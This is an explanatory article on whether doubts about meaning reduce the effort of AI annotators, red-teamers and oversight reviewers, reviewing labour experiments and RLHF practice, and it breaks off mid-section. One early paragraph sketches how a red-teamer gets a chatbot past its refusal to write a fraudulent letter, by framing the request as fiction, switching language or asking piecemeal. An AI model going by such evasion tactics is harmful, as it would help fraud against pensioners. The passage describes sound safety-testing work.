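# How doubts about meaning affect the effort of people who give AI feedback and oversight

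## What do people who give AI feedback and oversight do, and what counts as meaning in their work?

People who give AI feedback and oversight judge what an AI system produces or does. Developers use some of these judgements to train the system and others to find its faults before the public does, while some judgements help correct or stop a system that is already running. The people who make them range from crowdworkers who outline pedestrians in street photographs to doctors and lawyers who are paid by the hour for their expertise. Most of them seldom learn what became of a given judgement, and whoever pays them can seldom tell how much care went into it.

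People who give AI feedback and oversight often have occasion to doubt that their work matters. If such doubt makes people try less, their effort could drop without anyone noticing. Few researchers have studied them directly. Most of the evidence comes from other people doing other tasks, and how well it applies to these workers depends on what their work consists of.

### Three kinds of work

The most common kind of work is annotation, adding information to raw data so that a developer can use it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They count labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI answers) and production (writing a caption for a video) as annotation. Evaluation can involve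 fact-checking. A rater on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate a response of roughly 500 words, in a passage quoted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

Red-teaming is the search for harmful or unwanted behaviour in an AI system before others find it. For example, a red-teamer might test a chatbot that must not help anyone write a fraudulent letter to a pensioner. She asks for the letter outright, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for it as a scene in a novel, then in another language, then one innocent-looking paragraph at a time. If an attempt works, she records the exact wording and how bad the result was. If nothing works after an afternoon of trying, she reports that she found no failure, and her report would be the same if she had stopped after ten minutes.

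Human oversight is a person's review of an AI system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a long series of actions, such as running commands or opening web pages. Some reviewers approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Others read the record of a finished run to find out what went wrong. They can no longer stop anything, but they make the same sort of judgement. In one such task, described in the annotation guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026), the reviewer looks for the single earliest decision that led to a failed test at the end of a programming run. The reviewer finds the step that produced the error, asks which earlier decision led to that step, and keeps going back until the preceding steps contain no error.

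### From a comparison to a trained model

A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of unlabelled text. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that people then supply examples of right responses, and after that rank responses the model has written. The rankings usually influence the language model through an intermediate model.

A worker sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks one. This is a preference comparison. From many thousands of them the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes how likely a person is to prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

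$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Next the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. (A common variant skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.) The reward model therefore scores a vast number of answers that none of the workers will read, and each worker's choice affects the chatbot only in combination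 with everyone else's. The formula includes which answer the worker picked, but not how hard the worker thought about it.

### Why effort is hard to see

Employers cannot check every judgement against a right answer because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need the annotation if a right answer were available for every item. To catch careless judgements, employers instead rely mainly on agreement between workers and on test items with known answers, hidden among the real ones.

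Agreement among workers is weak evidence that they took care. A worker who always picks the longer answer will agree with every colleague who does the same, and will give the same verdict if shown the item again next month. According to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported whether the same annotator gave the same label twice. Planted test items are better evidence of care, but only if they resemble the rest of the work. They also need a known answer, which a matter of preference may not have.

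An employer can't infer carelessness from disagreement between reviewers either, especially when they judge agent runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step where failed runs went wrong. When two of them judged the same run, they named the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators who had completed a training round inspected each step. Their agreement on which steps were wrong was 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

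Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as worker error and refused to pay, though unclear instructions or unanswerable items were the more likely cause. Their own ten interviewees mostly blamed errors on tiredness and mental shortcuts. Nine of them had managed annotators and none was interviewed as a crowdworker, so their answers largely reflect managers' views.

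Chatbots have made the problem worse, because a worker can hand the task to one and submit a fluent result. Two of the ten interviewees mentioned the struggle to prevent this. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report on the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, under a headline saying they "cheated with AI".

### How the work has changed

Tagging images is still part of the work, but no longer the centre of it. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial listing, counted 4,968 open posts on 5 December 2026 and sorted them into twelve kinds, including data annotation, red-teaming and building practice environments for agents. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an excerpt from a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, explains why the work changed. Training on graded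 answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what a good one must contain.

Some of this work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing a bar exam. The handbook for the six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) required each item to be a single assertion that a reader could check on its own, with an explicit condition for passing. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for this work, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

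Rubrics also move people further from the answers they are judging. In a training run described in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had supplied about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. An AI judge then applied the criteria to every new answer, and its score was the reward. The experts supplied the criteria once, and they were reused through fifty rounds of training, which cost about $12 in judging fees.

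AI models soon began writing some of the criteria too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), they wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, which saved the researchers the cost of human annotation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) recommends learning the criteria from examples of expert writing "rather than hand-writing them".

The newest branch of this work is reading the records of agent runs, where people increasingly check labels drafted by an AI system. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,794 runs by coding agents to annotate, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled every label. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7, but no outward sign of it appeared until about step 16. A reviewer who waits for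 something to look wrong therefore starts reading too late. The two reviewers agreed closely, at 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. This may reflect careful reading, well-defined categories or reliance on the same AI draft, and the agreement scores alone are not enough to tell which.

The runs that *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected from web-searching agents averaged 65,100 tokens (word fragments), very roughly the length of a short novel. An AI assistant proposed where the error might be, and a single annotator confirmed, corrected or discarded the proposal. *Annotrace* (2026) builds this arrangement into a tool, in which a model answers the same questions as the human annotator.

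Some projects rely even less on people. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) validated its automated scoring against human labels on 100 examples. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude did all the annotation, with one copy of the model for each run. This doesn't mean that machines can replace people in general. On the search runs that Liang and colleagues had labelled by hand, the best automated method, using GPT-5.5, got the whole diagnosis and repair right in 32.3% of cases. Still, a worker who suspects that a machine could do the job has some grounds, because machines already do similar work.

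### What "meaning" means here

The experiments use a modest definition of meaning. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) counts work as meaningful to the extent that it has recognition, purpose or both. Work has recognition when another person acknowledges that it was done, with or without praise or pay. It has purpose when the worker understands that it connects, however loosely, to some objective. The worker need not care about the objective or approve of it.

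Experimenters can easily remove both parts in a laboratory. Ariely and colleagues paid students to find pairs of letters on printed sheets. For some students, the experimenter looked over each sheet, which had the student's name on it, and filed it. For others, he put the sheets on a pile unread or shredded them immediately. All the students knew they were taking part in research, so in one sense the work served the same purpose in every group, but the groups differed in how hard it was to overlook the pointlessness of the task. By the same reasoning, the meaning of a labeller's work depends on what she can see of its use, so a label that is valuable to the developer can be meaningless to her.

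People who work on AI systems can doubt the worth of a task for four different reasons.

A worker may suspect that their output is thrown away. An industry account excerpted by Longreads (2026) describes projects that vanish without explanation. The interface and chat channel disappear, and the documents are locked. The data may well have gone into a model, but the worker can't tell, so this is a doubt about the work's purpose.

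Or she may think that a machine could do the work anyway. Her output is still used and still serves its purpose, but the result would be the same without her. Neither half of the definition quite covers this dispensability, since a task can be acknowledged and useful without needing her in particular. Experiments with shredded paper therefore cannot settle how dispensability affects effort.

People can feel a loss of recognition, believing that nobody notices their work, even when everyone agrees that the work is important. When one annotator handles each case alone, as in the project of Liang and colleagues, no colleague reads the same run. A score against planted test items does not obviously replace a colleague's recognition, because it may involve no other person.

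Finally, workers may dislike the purpose of their work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan, a journalist who spent six months training xAI's chatbot Grok, said she had wondered, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" A Mercor contractor quoted by Fortune (2026) jokes with friends about the same thing. By the definition above, such work still has meaning, because work can have a purpose that the worker doesn't approve of. It lacks mission alignment, which is how much a worker cares about the cause the work serves. This doubt is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the output is thrown away, because a person who fears she is training her replacement believes her work has an effect.

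These remarks come from interviews and first-person accounts. They show that some workers have such thoughts, but not how many do or whether those workers are less careful.

Economists also separate the meaning of a task from the meaning of a job. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) describe the meaning of a job as a broad assessment, tied to whether the work satisfies a person's needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Task meaning is how important a single activity seems, personally or socially. This definition is a little more demanding than that of Ariely and colleagues, because an unwelcome purpose could make the activity seem less important.

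People can value a job even when they find little meaning in its tasks. Darius Osborne, another of the journalists in the Reuters Institute article, checks AI-generated videos for Meta and feels that he uses none of his professional skills. Yet he values the job because its pay lets him go on reporting in his free time. A survey of job satisfaction could miss how he feels about checking hundreds of videos, and an experiment on a ten-minute task could miss his reasons for turning up. Many labellers don't have a job like Osborne's. They pick up tasks one at a time from a platform that does not formally employ them, so any meaning they find in the work may come mostly from the tasks themselves.

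## Do people put in less effort when their work seems pointless?

In two sets of experiments and one real project, people did less work or did it less carefully when it seemed pointless. The experimenters took the meaning out of a task without changing the pay or the instructions, while the real project lost its purpose by accident. None of these people was giving feedback to an AI system, though those in one experiment did similar work, labelling images on an online platform.

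"Less effort" can mean that a person stops sooner or keeps working with less care. Employers notice when people stop because fewer items get finished, but they can easily miss carelessness.

### Letter sheets and a falling wage

Ariely and colleagues designed their letter-sheet experiment to find out when people stop working. They recruited 104 students at MIT, each of whom worked alone. Each sheet contained ten pairs of adjacent s's, and the student had to find all ten. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each one after that paid 5 cents less. After each sheet, the student chose whether to do another for the lower pay or take the money and leave.

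Suppose a student finds the task so dull that she wants at least 20 cents for a sheet. She will do the sheet that pays 20 cents and turn down the one that pays 15. Twenty cents is then her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will still do one more unit of work. The pay for sheet number $n$ is

$$w(n) = 60 - 5n \text{ cents},$$

so the experimenter can work out her reservation wage, to within five cents, from the number of sheets she finished. At a constant 30 cents a sheet, this student and another who would work for 2 cents would both carry on, and nobody could tell them apart.

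Students whose sheets the experimenter looked over and filed completed 9.03 sheets on average. Those whose sheets he piled up unread completed 6.77, and those whose sheets he shredded completed 6.34. The three groups' reservation wages were 14.85, 26.14 and 28.29 cents, respectively.

The effect looks bigger when measured by pay than by the number of sheets completed. Ariely and colleagues emphasise that the reservation wage almost doubled when nobody acknowledged the work, but the ignored students still completed three quarters as many sheets as the acknowledged ones. The true gap may have been wider, because almost half of the acknowledged students carried on until the pay reached zero, and the experiment could not measure how many more sheets they would have done.

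Students whose sheets were ignored or shredded stopped sooner, although simple economic reasoning predicts that they would work longer. Their money was easier to earn, because nobody checked their sheets and a student could have found three pairs, handed the sheet in and collected the full payment. When Ariely and colleagues went through the ignored group's sheets afterwards, they found no cheating. They couldn't check the shredded sheets, so their experiment doesn't show how carefully people work when they know their work will be shredded immediately.

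### Why being ignored was nearly as bad as being shredded

The ignored students did 2.26 fewer sheets than the acknowledged ones. Those whose work was shredded did only 0.43 fewer than the ignored students, and a gap that large would turn up about one time in four even if shredding made no difference. The small difference surprised Ariely and colleagues, who had expected people to react much more strongly to seeing their work destroyed.

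A likely reason is that the ignored students' work had already lost most of its meaning for them. Nobody read their sheets or knew whose they were, and the instructions had told them in advance that the sheets would go on a pile, so shredding the sheets would have taken away little more.

This part of the result is less certain than the main one. Ariely and colleagues also tested whether the step from acknowledged to ignored mattered more than the step from ignored to shredded, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.064$). With about 35 students in each group, the study could have missed a small further drop in effort from shredding.

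It's also unclear which part of the acknowledgement kept people going. It could have helped that their name was on the sheet, that the experimenter looked at it, or that it was filed. They may also have been reluctant to walk out on someone who was taking an interest. Ariely and colleagues suggest that supervision can raise effort if workers see it as interest in them.

Most labellers seldom hear what became of their work, so they are more like the students whose work was ignored than those whose work was shredded. If the result carries over to labellers, an employer who never responds to their work can reduce their effort, even without throwing any of it away.

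### Lego figures that don't last

Ariely and colleagues then tried a physical task. Forty male students at Harvard built Bionicles, 40-piece Lego figures. The first figure took about ten minutes and paid $2.00. Each later figure paid 11 cents less than the one before, down to a minimum of 2 cents.

Half of the students piled their finished figures on the desk. Each of the others had only two boxes of pieces, so while he built his second figure, the experimenter took the first one apart and put the pieces back in the box for him to build again. Ariely and colleagues named this condition after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill for ever. The experimenter kept a visible count in both groups, so everyone knew equally well how many figures he had made.

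Students whose finished figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, against 7.2 for those who watched theirs being taken apart and put back in the box. The typical student in the first group stopped when the pay per figure fell to $1.01, and the typical student in the second stopped at $1.40. The figures left on the desk were of no use to anyone either, so students did not need a good purpose to keep working, as long as their work was not undone in front of them.

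The dismantling also changed who worked most. A fast builder earns more per hour and so has more reason to continue. Among students who kept their figures, the faster ones built more, with a correlation of 0.84 between speed and number built, where 1 is a perfect match. In the dismantling group the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Practice explains some of this, since people get quicker as they build. But the difference remained when Ariely and colleagues used only the speed of the first figure. The correlation was then 0.45 for students who kept their figures and −0.27 for the dismantling group.

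So the fast builders in the dismantling group stopped even though their speed should have given them a reason to keep building. If skilled AI raters behave the same way, an employer that gives them pointless work would lose the extra output of its fastest raters. But correlations from twenty people are very imprecise, and this one needs to be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

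People also underestimate the effect. Ariely and colleagues paid a separate group to guess how much the two groups would differ. Nearly all guessed the right direction, but their average guess was about half the real difference. A manager who relies on intuition might make the same mistake.

### Labelling cells for the bin

The closest experiment for data labelling is Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). They posted an image-labelling job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The 2,471 workers who accepted it, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, did not know they were in an experiment. They were asked to click on the centre of every cell in medical images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes to label.

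Before starting, every worker had to watch an unpaid training video of about three minutes and pass a short quiz. Chandler and Kapelner split the workers at random into three groups:

- **Stated purpose.** The video thanked these workers and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could label. It called the cells "cancerous tumor cells", and the labelling screen mentioned tumour cells in eight places.
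- **No context.** These workers got the same instructions, but the cells were just "objects of interest". They heard no reason for the work and no thanks.
- **Discarded work.** These workers saw the no-context video, but first read a warning that their labels would not be recorded, with an offer to leave. They had to confirm in the quiz that they understood this. A message in red repeated it while they worked, and another after every image.

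The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, which was the rate for every image after that. Chandler and Kapelner had assembled the images from clusters of cells whose positions they knew, so every image was a planted test item and they could score every click.

| | Stated purpose | No context | Discarded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
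| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within 2 pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Cells marked within 5 pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Rating of the task as meaningful (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

The accuracy figures in the table are averages over workers who labelled at least one image, with each worker counted once.

Compared with no context, a stated purpose raised the share of workers who labelled five or more images by 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a quarter. In Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis, it hardly changed fine accuracy, meaning clicks within two pixels of the centre. Warning workers that their work would be discarded lowered fine accuracy by 7.2 points, but the drop in the number of high-output workers was too small to distinguish from chance.

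The way the job paid may explain this. A worker whose labels are thrown away still earns money for each image, so she has a reason to label another. But she earns nothing extra for placing each click exactly, and doing so helps nobody. A worker who believes she is helping cancer researchers values each image beyond the few cents it pays, so she keeps going after the pay drops below what she would otherwise accept. Chandler and Kapelner suggest more cautiously that meaning may affect how workers divide their energy between doing more work and doing it well.

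This experiment and the one with letter sheets had fairly similar results for how much work people did. In both, people did more when they got some recognition or purpose than when they got none, and telling them that what they produced would be destroyed made little further difference.

Chandler and Kapelner expected Indian workers to care less about meaning than American workers, because more of them relied on the site for their main income, but found no reliable difference between the two countries. Accuracy in the discarded-work group fell by 6.1 points in the United States and 8.7 points in India. This comparison is relevant to AI labelling, which employers also spread across richer and poorer countries.

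### How solid is the pattern?

The contrast between quantity and quality is less clear than it appears from the main figures. The 7.2-point drop in accuracy comes from an analysis of images, in which a worker who labelled thirty images counts thirty times. When each worker counts once, as in the table, the drop is 3.7 points. The drop must therefore have been largest among people who labelled many images.

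A stated purpose also raised fine accuracy more when each worker counts once, by 2.5 points compared with 0.7 points in the analysis of images. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance would seldom produce a gap of 2.5 or 3.7 points, so purpose may have led workers to take more care as well as do more images. The improvement is harder to see across images partly because the purpose group did more of them, and workers who went past their tenth image were 14 points less accurate.

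The figure for the average worker is more useful to a psychologist who wants to know how a typical person reacts. If a developer trains a model on the labels, the larger drop would affect its data, because that data consists of labeled images.

Chandler and Kapelner also did not show that pointlessness has no effect on quantity. The share of high-output workers was 2.8 percentage points lower in the discarded-work group than in the no-context group, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. These results are as consistent with a moderate fall as with no change. The share of people who took part was also 4 points lower in the discarded-work group, a result just short of the usual standard of significance ($p = 0.057$). However, only that group had received an explicit offer to leave, which may explain some of those departures.

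People took less care, but the drop was limited. Those who knew their labels would be discarded still clicked within five pixels of the centre for 88% of the cells. They kept finding the cells, and the decline was mostly in precision. Chandler and Kapelner noticed a similar difference in workers' comments. One man in the purpose group apologised that his mouse was too sensitive to click accurately, even when he zoomed all the way in, while nobody in the discarded-work group left a similar apology.

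### Did the labellers lose a sense of meaning?

The drop in accuracy may not be an effect of lost meaning. At the end of the job, Chandler and Kapelner asked workers to rate how enjoyable, purposeful and meaningful the task had been, and how much accomplishment and recognition they had felt. The discarded-work group did not give significantly lower ratings than the no-context group on any of the five questions. Chandler and Kapelner concede that the warning may not have had the effect they intended.

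Perhaps the workers who minded most had already left, since only people who finished the job answered the questions. It's also possible that the no-context group had little meaning to lose, though a score of 3.5 out of 5 is not especially low. Some of these workers had guessed what the job was for, and one wrote that assuming the objects were cells made the task "kind of interesting". The warning that the labels would not be saved also gave a reason, "because we are testing our system", and a worker could reasonably think that helping to test a system was worth doing.

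If the warning drove away the most conscientious people, average accuracy would fall even if nobody who stayed became less careful. Chandler and Kapelner assume, without being able to check, that the people who left would have been the sloppiest. In that case, the true loss of care was larger than the one they measured.

The departures can explain at most about half of the drop in fine accuracy. If the warning drove away 4 workers in every 100, and each of them would have marked every cell perfectly, losing them would have lowered the average from 65.1% to about 63.2%. The actual figure was 61.4%. Most of the drop probably came from people who stayed and took less care.

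Why they took less care is harder to settle. On Mechanical Turk an employer can normally penalise bad work, so workers in the other two groups had some reason to be careful. The discarded-work group knew that nobody would save their labels and that they would receive their money anyway. Chandler and Kapelner offer this explanation themselves: people who know that nobody will check have no incentive to click carefully. (The software did secretly look for workers who found 20% of the cells or fewer, but it caught few people, and no group more than another.)

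So the fall in accuracy may have little to do with meaning. The warning removed both the purpose of the labels and the risk of getting caught, and ratings of meaning barely moved. The comparison between a stated purpose and no context is a cleaner test because those two groups had the same pay and the same chance of rejection, and the purpose group rated the task as far more meaningful. It shows most clearly that a stated purpose brings in more people and keeps them working longer.

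The distinction matters for AI labelling, where pointless work is often still checked. An annotator may be convinced that the developer will never use her labels, but also know that she will lose the job if she mislabels the items that have known answers. Chandler and Kapelner had no group in that position, so their result doesn't show what she would do.

### When a finished job loses its purpose

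In the experiments with sheets, Lego and cells, people knew while they worked that the product would not last. AI feedback workers more often find out later, if at all, for example when a project disappears overnight. Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins (2017) studied a case like this in *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared*, without having to deceive anyone.

Chadi and colleagues hired 140 people for a single half-day job, as they explain in a post on a London School of Economics blog. The workers made an inventory of business reports that an archive had collected over decades. Then the project was unexpectedly cancelled, and the inventory no longer served its purpose. The researchers could now truthfully tell some of the workers that their work had turned out to be useless, and leave others believing that it had been useful.

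A week after the inventory, they invited the workers to fill in an online survey. Each worker first read one of three messages, according to *Meaningless Work Threatens Employees’ Job Performance*, a press release from IWH, the German research institute where Jeworrek works. Some read a reminder that the inventory had been meaningful. Others learned that the archive had since closed down. A third group learned that the inventory had lost its original purpose but would still be useful for research on how people behave at work. Everyone received the same fixed payment for the survey, however much effort they put in.

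Workers who learned only that the archive had closed put in much less effort on the survey. Workers who also heard about the research use worked as hard as those who still believed in the original purpose. Chadi and colleagues write that the substitute purpose "perfectly compensates" for the loss.

The substitute-purpose group also learned that the job they had signed up for had failed, so the bad news alone can't explain why the others put in less effort. The survey can't explain it either, because it was the same for everyone and was still as useful as before. Doubt about the finished job spread to the new one. If the same happens in AI feedback, annotators whose last project came to nothing might take less care on the next, even if it is worthwhile.

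"Perfectly" is probably too strong for this evidence. Even if all 140 workers answered the survey and split evenly, each group would have fewer than fifty people. With groups that small, a substitute that restored most of the lost effort could easily look as if it restored all of it.

The workers' responses also depended partly on how trusting they were and how inclined to return favours, which suggests that some were reacting to the employer as well as to the lost purpose. The news affected their emotions too, but Chadi and colleagues could not establish a clear link between how people felt and how well they worked. Cassar and Meier's review of economic research on meaning at work points to evidence that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job. An average fall in effort can therefore hide differences between people who stop trying and people who don't mind at all.

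### When bad news helps

Two of the same researchers later found that news of failure can make people work harder. For *The Good News about Bad News*, Jeworrek, Mertins and Vlassopoulos (2021) hired temporary workers to recruit volunteers by phone. An earlier attempt by post had failed, and the researchers told only some of the callers about that failure.

The callers who knew the mailing had failed did better. An earlier version of *The Good News about Bad News* reports that they dialled about 14% more numbers and completed about 20% more interviews. It made no difference whether a caller had worked on the mailing. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students to help a campaign against food waste without pay, and the effect was in the same direction.

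This result differs from that of the archive experiment, although people in both learned that earlier work had failed. The reason may be that only one group still had the same goal to work for. The organisation still needed volunteers, so the failure of the letters made the telephone calls more important. After the archive closed, nobody needed the inventory, and the survey that followed had a different goal.

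On this reading, people can tolerate wasted effort as long as the goal remains and their next piece of work might still achieve it. An annotator would be in the callers' position if she learned that her last batch had failed to fix a fault in a chatbot and that the developer was trying again. She would be closer to the archive workers if she found the project deleted without explanation. Nobody has tested either prediction on annotators.

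### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the three experiments, with the same task and groups but new people. The Lego experiment supports the result of the letter-sheet experiment, but the same team ran both. Chandler and Kapelner tested the idea in a real labour market with a far larger sample, and their finding on quantity agrees with Ariely and colleagues'. But they changed the task, the workers and the form of recognition, so they tested the general idea rather than the original result.

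The missing replications matter most for the letter sheets and the Lego figures, where the groups were small and the effects large. In another well-known experiment, Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people performed better when someone else set them evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated that study in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. This doesn't refute the letter-sheet result, because deadlines are a different subject from meaning, but it does show why a striking effect in a small group of students needs a second test by other researchers.

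The cell-labelling experiment ought to be the easiest to repeat because, as Chandler and Kapelner pointed out, anyone could download the code for a Mechanical Turk experiment and run it again. But the site has changed since 2012. Kay (2025) compared answers to pairs of survey statements on three platforms. On Connect and Prolific, people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other in most pairs. On Mechanical Turk, they tended to agree with both in over 96% of pairs, which suggests that many people there were answering without reading. Neither attention checks nor recruiting only workers with high reputations solved the problem. Kay concluded that data from the site "simply cannot be trusted".

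A repeat would therefore need a different platform. It could also include workers who know that their labels will be checked and then thrown away, a group that Chandler and Kapelner lacked.

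## Do people try less when a machine shares the work or made what they are checking?

People sometimes try less, though the effects found so far are small or uncertain. People who believed an AI had written some slogans were slightly less likely to offer one of their own. People who believed a robot had already inspected some circuit boards overlooked more faults. But people who had just read a story labelled as written by ChatGPT worked at least as hard afterwards as people who thought a human had written it.

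The work in these experiments had a purpose, unlike filling in a sheet that will be shredded. A health campaign needs a slogan, and a factory needs to find its faulty boards. The doubt here is whether the person is needed, because a machine may already have done most of the work. None of these experiments were designed to study AI feedback workers, but rating the slogans was a lot like rating a chatbot's answers.

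### The same slogans from a machine or a professional

Nikolova and colleagues ran the slogan experiment in early 2025, as part of two nationally representative online surveys. The 1,511 American and 2,117 Dutch participants read that many people drink too little water, and that their task would be to help choose a slogan for a campaign about this. They rated how meaningful the task seemed, from 1 to 7, and then scored three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness.

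All participants saw the same three slogans. Half read that a marketing professional had written them, and half read that AI-powered marketing software had. Telling people that an AI system made a piece of work, whoever really made it, is called AI attribution. It lets researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the work's quality.

Afterwards the participants rated the meaning of the task again and said how far they trusted the supposed author. Finally, they could add a slogan of their own. This measured discretionary effort, which is care or extra work that is neither required nor directly paid for. Nikolova and two colleagues read the replies separately and counted those that at least two of the three considered real slogans. About 26% of participants wrote one.

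They did not predict which way the label would push people, because they saw reasons for both. A person who checks a machine's work might feel more needed than one who checks a professional's, since she is the only human in the process. She might also want to show that a human can add something the machine can't. Or she might feel that the machine has done the creative part and left her to approve it, so another slogan from her would seem unnecessary.

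The results only modestly supported the second account. The table shows how the AI label changed each answer, after adjustment for age, gender, education, work, marriage and income. The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning of the task (1 to 7) | −0.10 ± 0.17 | −0.07 ± 0.11 | −0.09 ± 0.08 |
| Offered a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 ± 5.5 | −4.4 ± 3.7 | −3.4 ± 2.7 |
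| Trust in the author's creativity (1 to 5) | −0.48 ± 0.15 | −0.31 ± 0.08 | −0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Rated creativity of the slogans (1 to 5) | −0.06 ± 0.12 | −0.11 ± 0.07 | −0.09 ± 0.05 |

The loss of meaning was too small to detect in either country alone. In the combined sample it was 0.07 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of around 0.2 small. Comparing the final ratings of people who began with the same rating gave a loss of 0.05 standard deviations, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

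For some participants, doing the task lowered ratings of meaning far more than the AI label did. Among Dutch people who thought a professional had written the three slogans they judged, the average rating fell by 0.47 points between the first question and the second. The AI label lowered it by only another 0.07, so their disappointment with the task had little to do with AI.

The effect on effort was larger. The AI label lowered the share of people who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the usual share. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the Netherlands, but the results don't show that Dutch and American people respond differently. The American estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the Dutch one, and the difference between the countries could easily be chance ($p = 0.248$).

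The combined figure for both countries, 3.4 points, is also closer to the Dutch result than a simple average of the two countries' results would be. One likely reason is that Nikolova and colleagues weighted the American answers to match the population when they analysed them alone, but not when they combined the samples. The combined figure therefore depends somewhat on how they calculated it.

Chance differences between the two Dutch groups explain little of the effect. The people who got the AI label were slightly older and less educated, and less educated people offered fewer slogans whatever the label. But adjusting for such differences only reduced the effect from 4.6 points to 4.4.

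Conscientiousness made no reliable difference to effort in either country. Among Dutch participants with below-average conscientiousness scores, the label lowered the perceived meaning of the task by 0.22 points, while the others hardly reacted. But this was the only clear difference among 20 comparisons by personality, and the American results went in the opposite direction.

### What an AI rater might hold back

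Nikolova and colleagues measured whether people would add an extra slogan, but had no way to tell how attentively they scored the slogans they were given. For someone who rates chatbot answers, the nearest equivalent to the extra slogan would be an optional note on what is wrong with an answer, or an offer to write a better one. The experiment gives some reason to expect fewer of these, but little evidence about whether raters would pick the better of two answers less reliably.

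Her situation also differs in that she always knows a machine wrote the answers. The experiment compares someone in her position with someone who thinks she is judging a professional's work, and few developers could offer her that. How much the AI system appears to have done before she starts might vary, though.

Nikolova and colleagues note in their Brookings summary of the research, *When people think AI did the creative work*, that participants judged work labelled as AI-made but didn't work with an AI system themselves. They suggest that small effects could add up for workers who see AI output often. But people might equally get used to it, and a survey that lasts a few minutes can't show which happens.

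Other researchers asked people to imagine such work instead of doing it, and found what look like larger losses of meaning. Nikolova and colleagues describe three experiments by Zhang and Amos (2026), with 702 American participants in total. The participants read about artists who made their own work, artists who wrote prompts for an AI system and artists who corrected its output. They judged both kinds of work with AI to be less meaningful, mainly because the artists had less freedom and less use for their skills. In a similar study by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), people expected a job to mean more if they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for them. Monitoring a machine that did the rest appealed to them less. But people who imagine a job may be saying what they think about AI in general, so their answers are weaker evidence than whether someone actually wrote a slogan.

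### More typing after a story by ChatGPT

An earlier experiment had a result in the opposite direction. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 Americans to read the first part of a short story about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written all of it in the style of the published author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the rest were told ChatGPT had.

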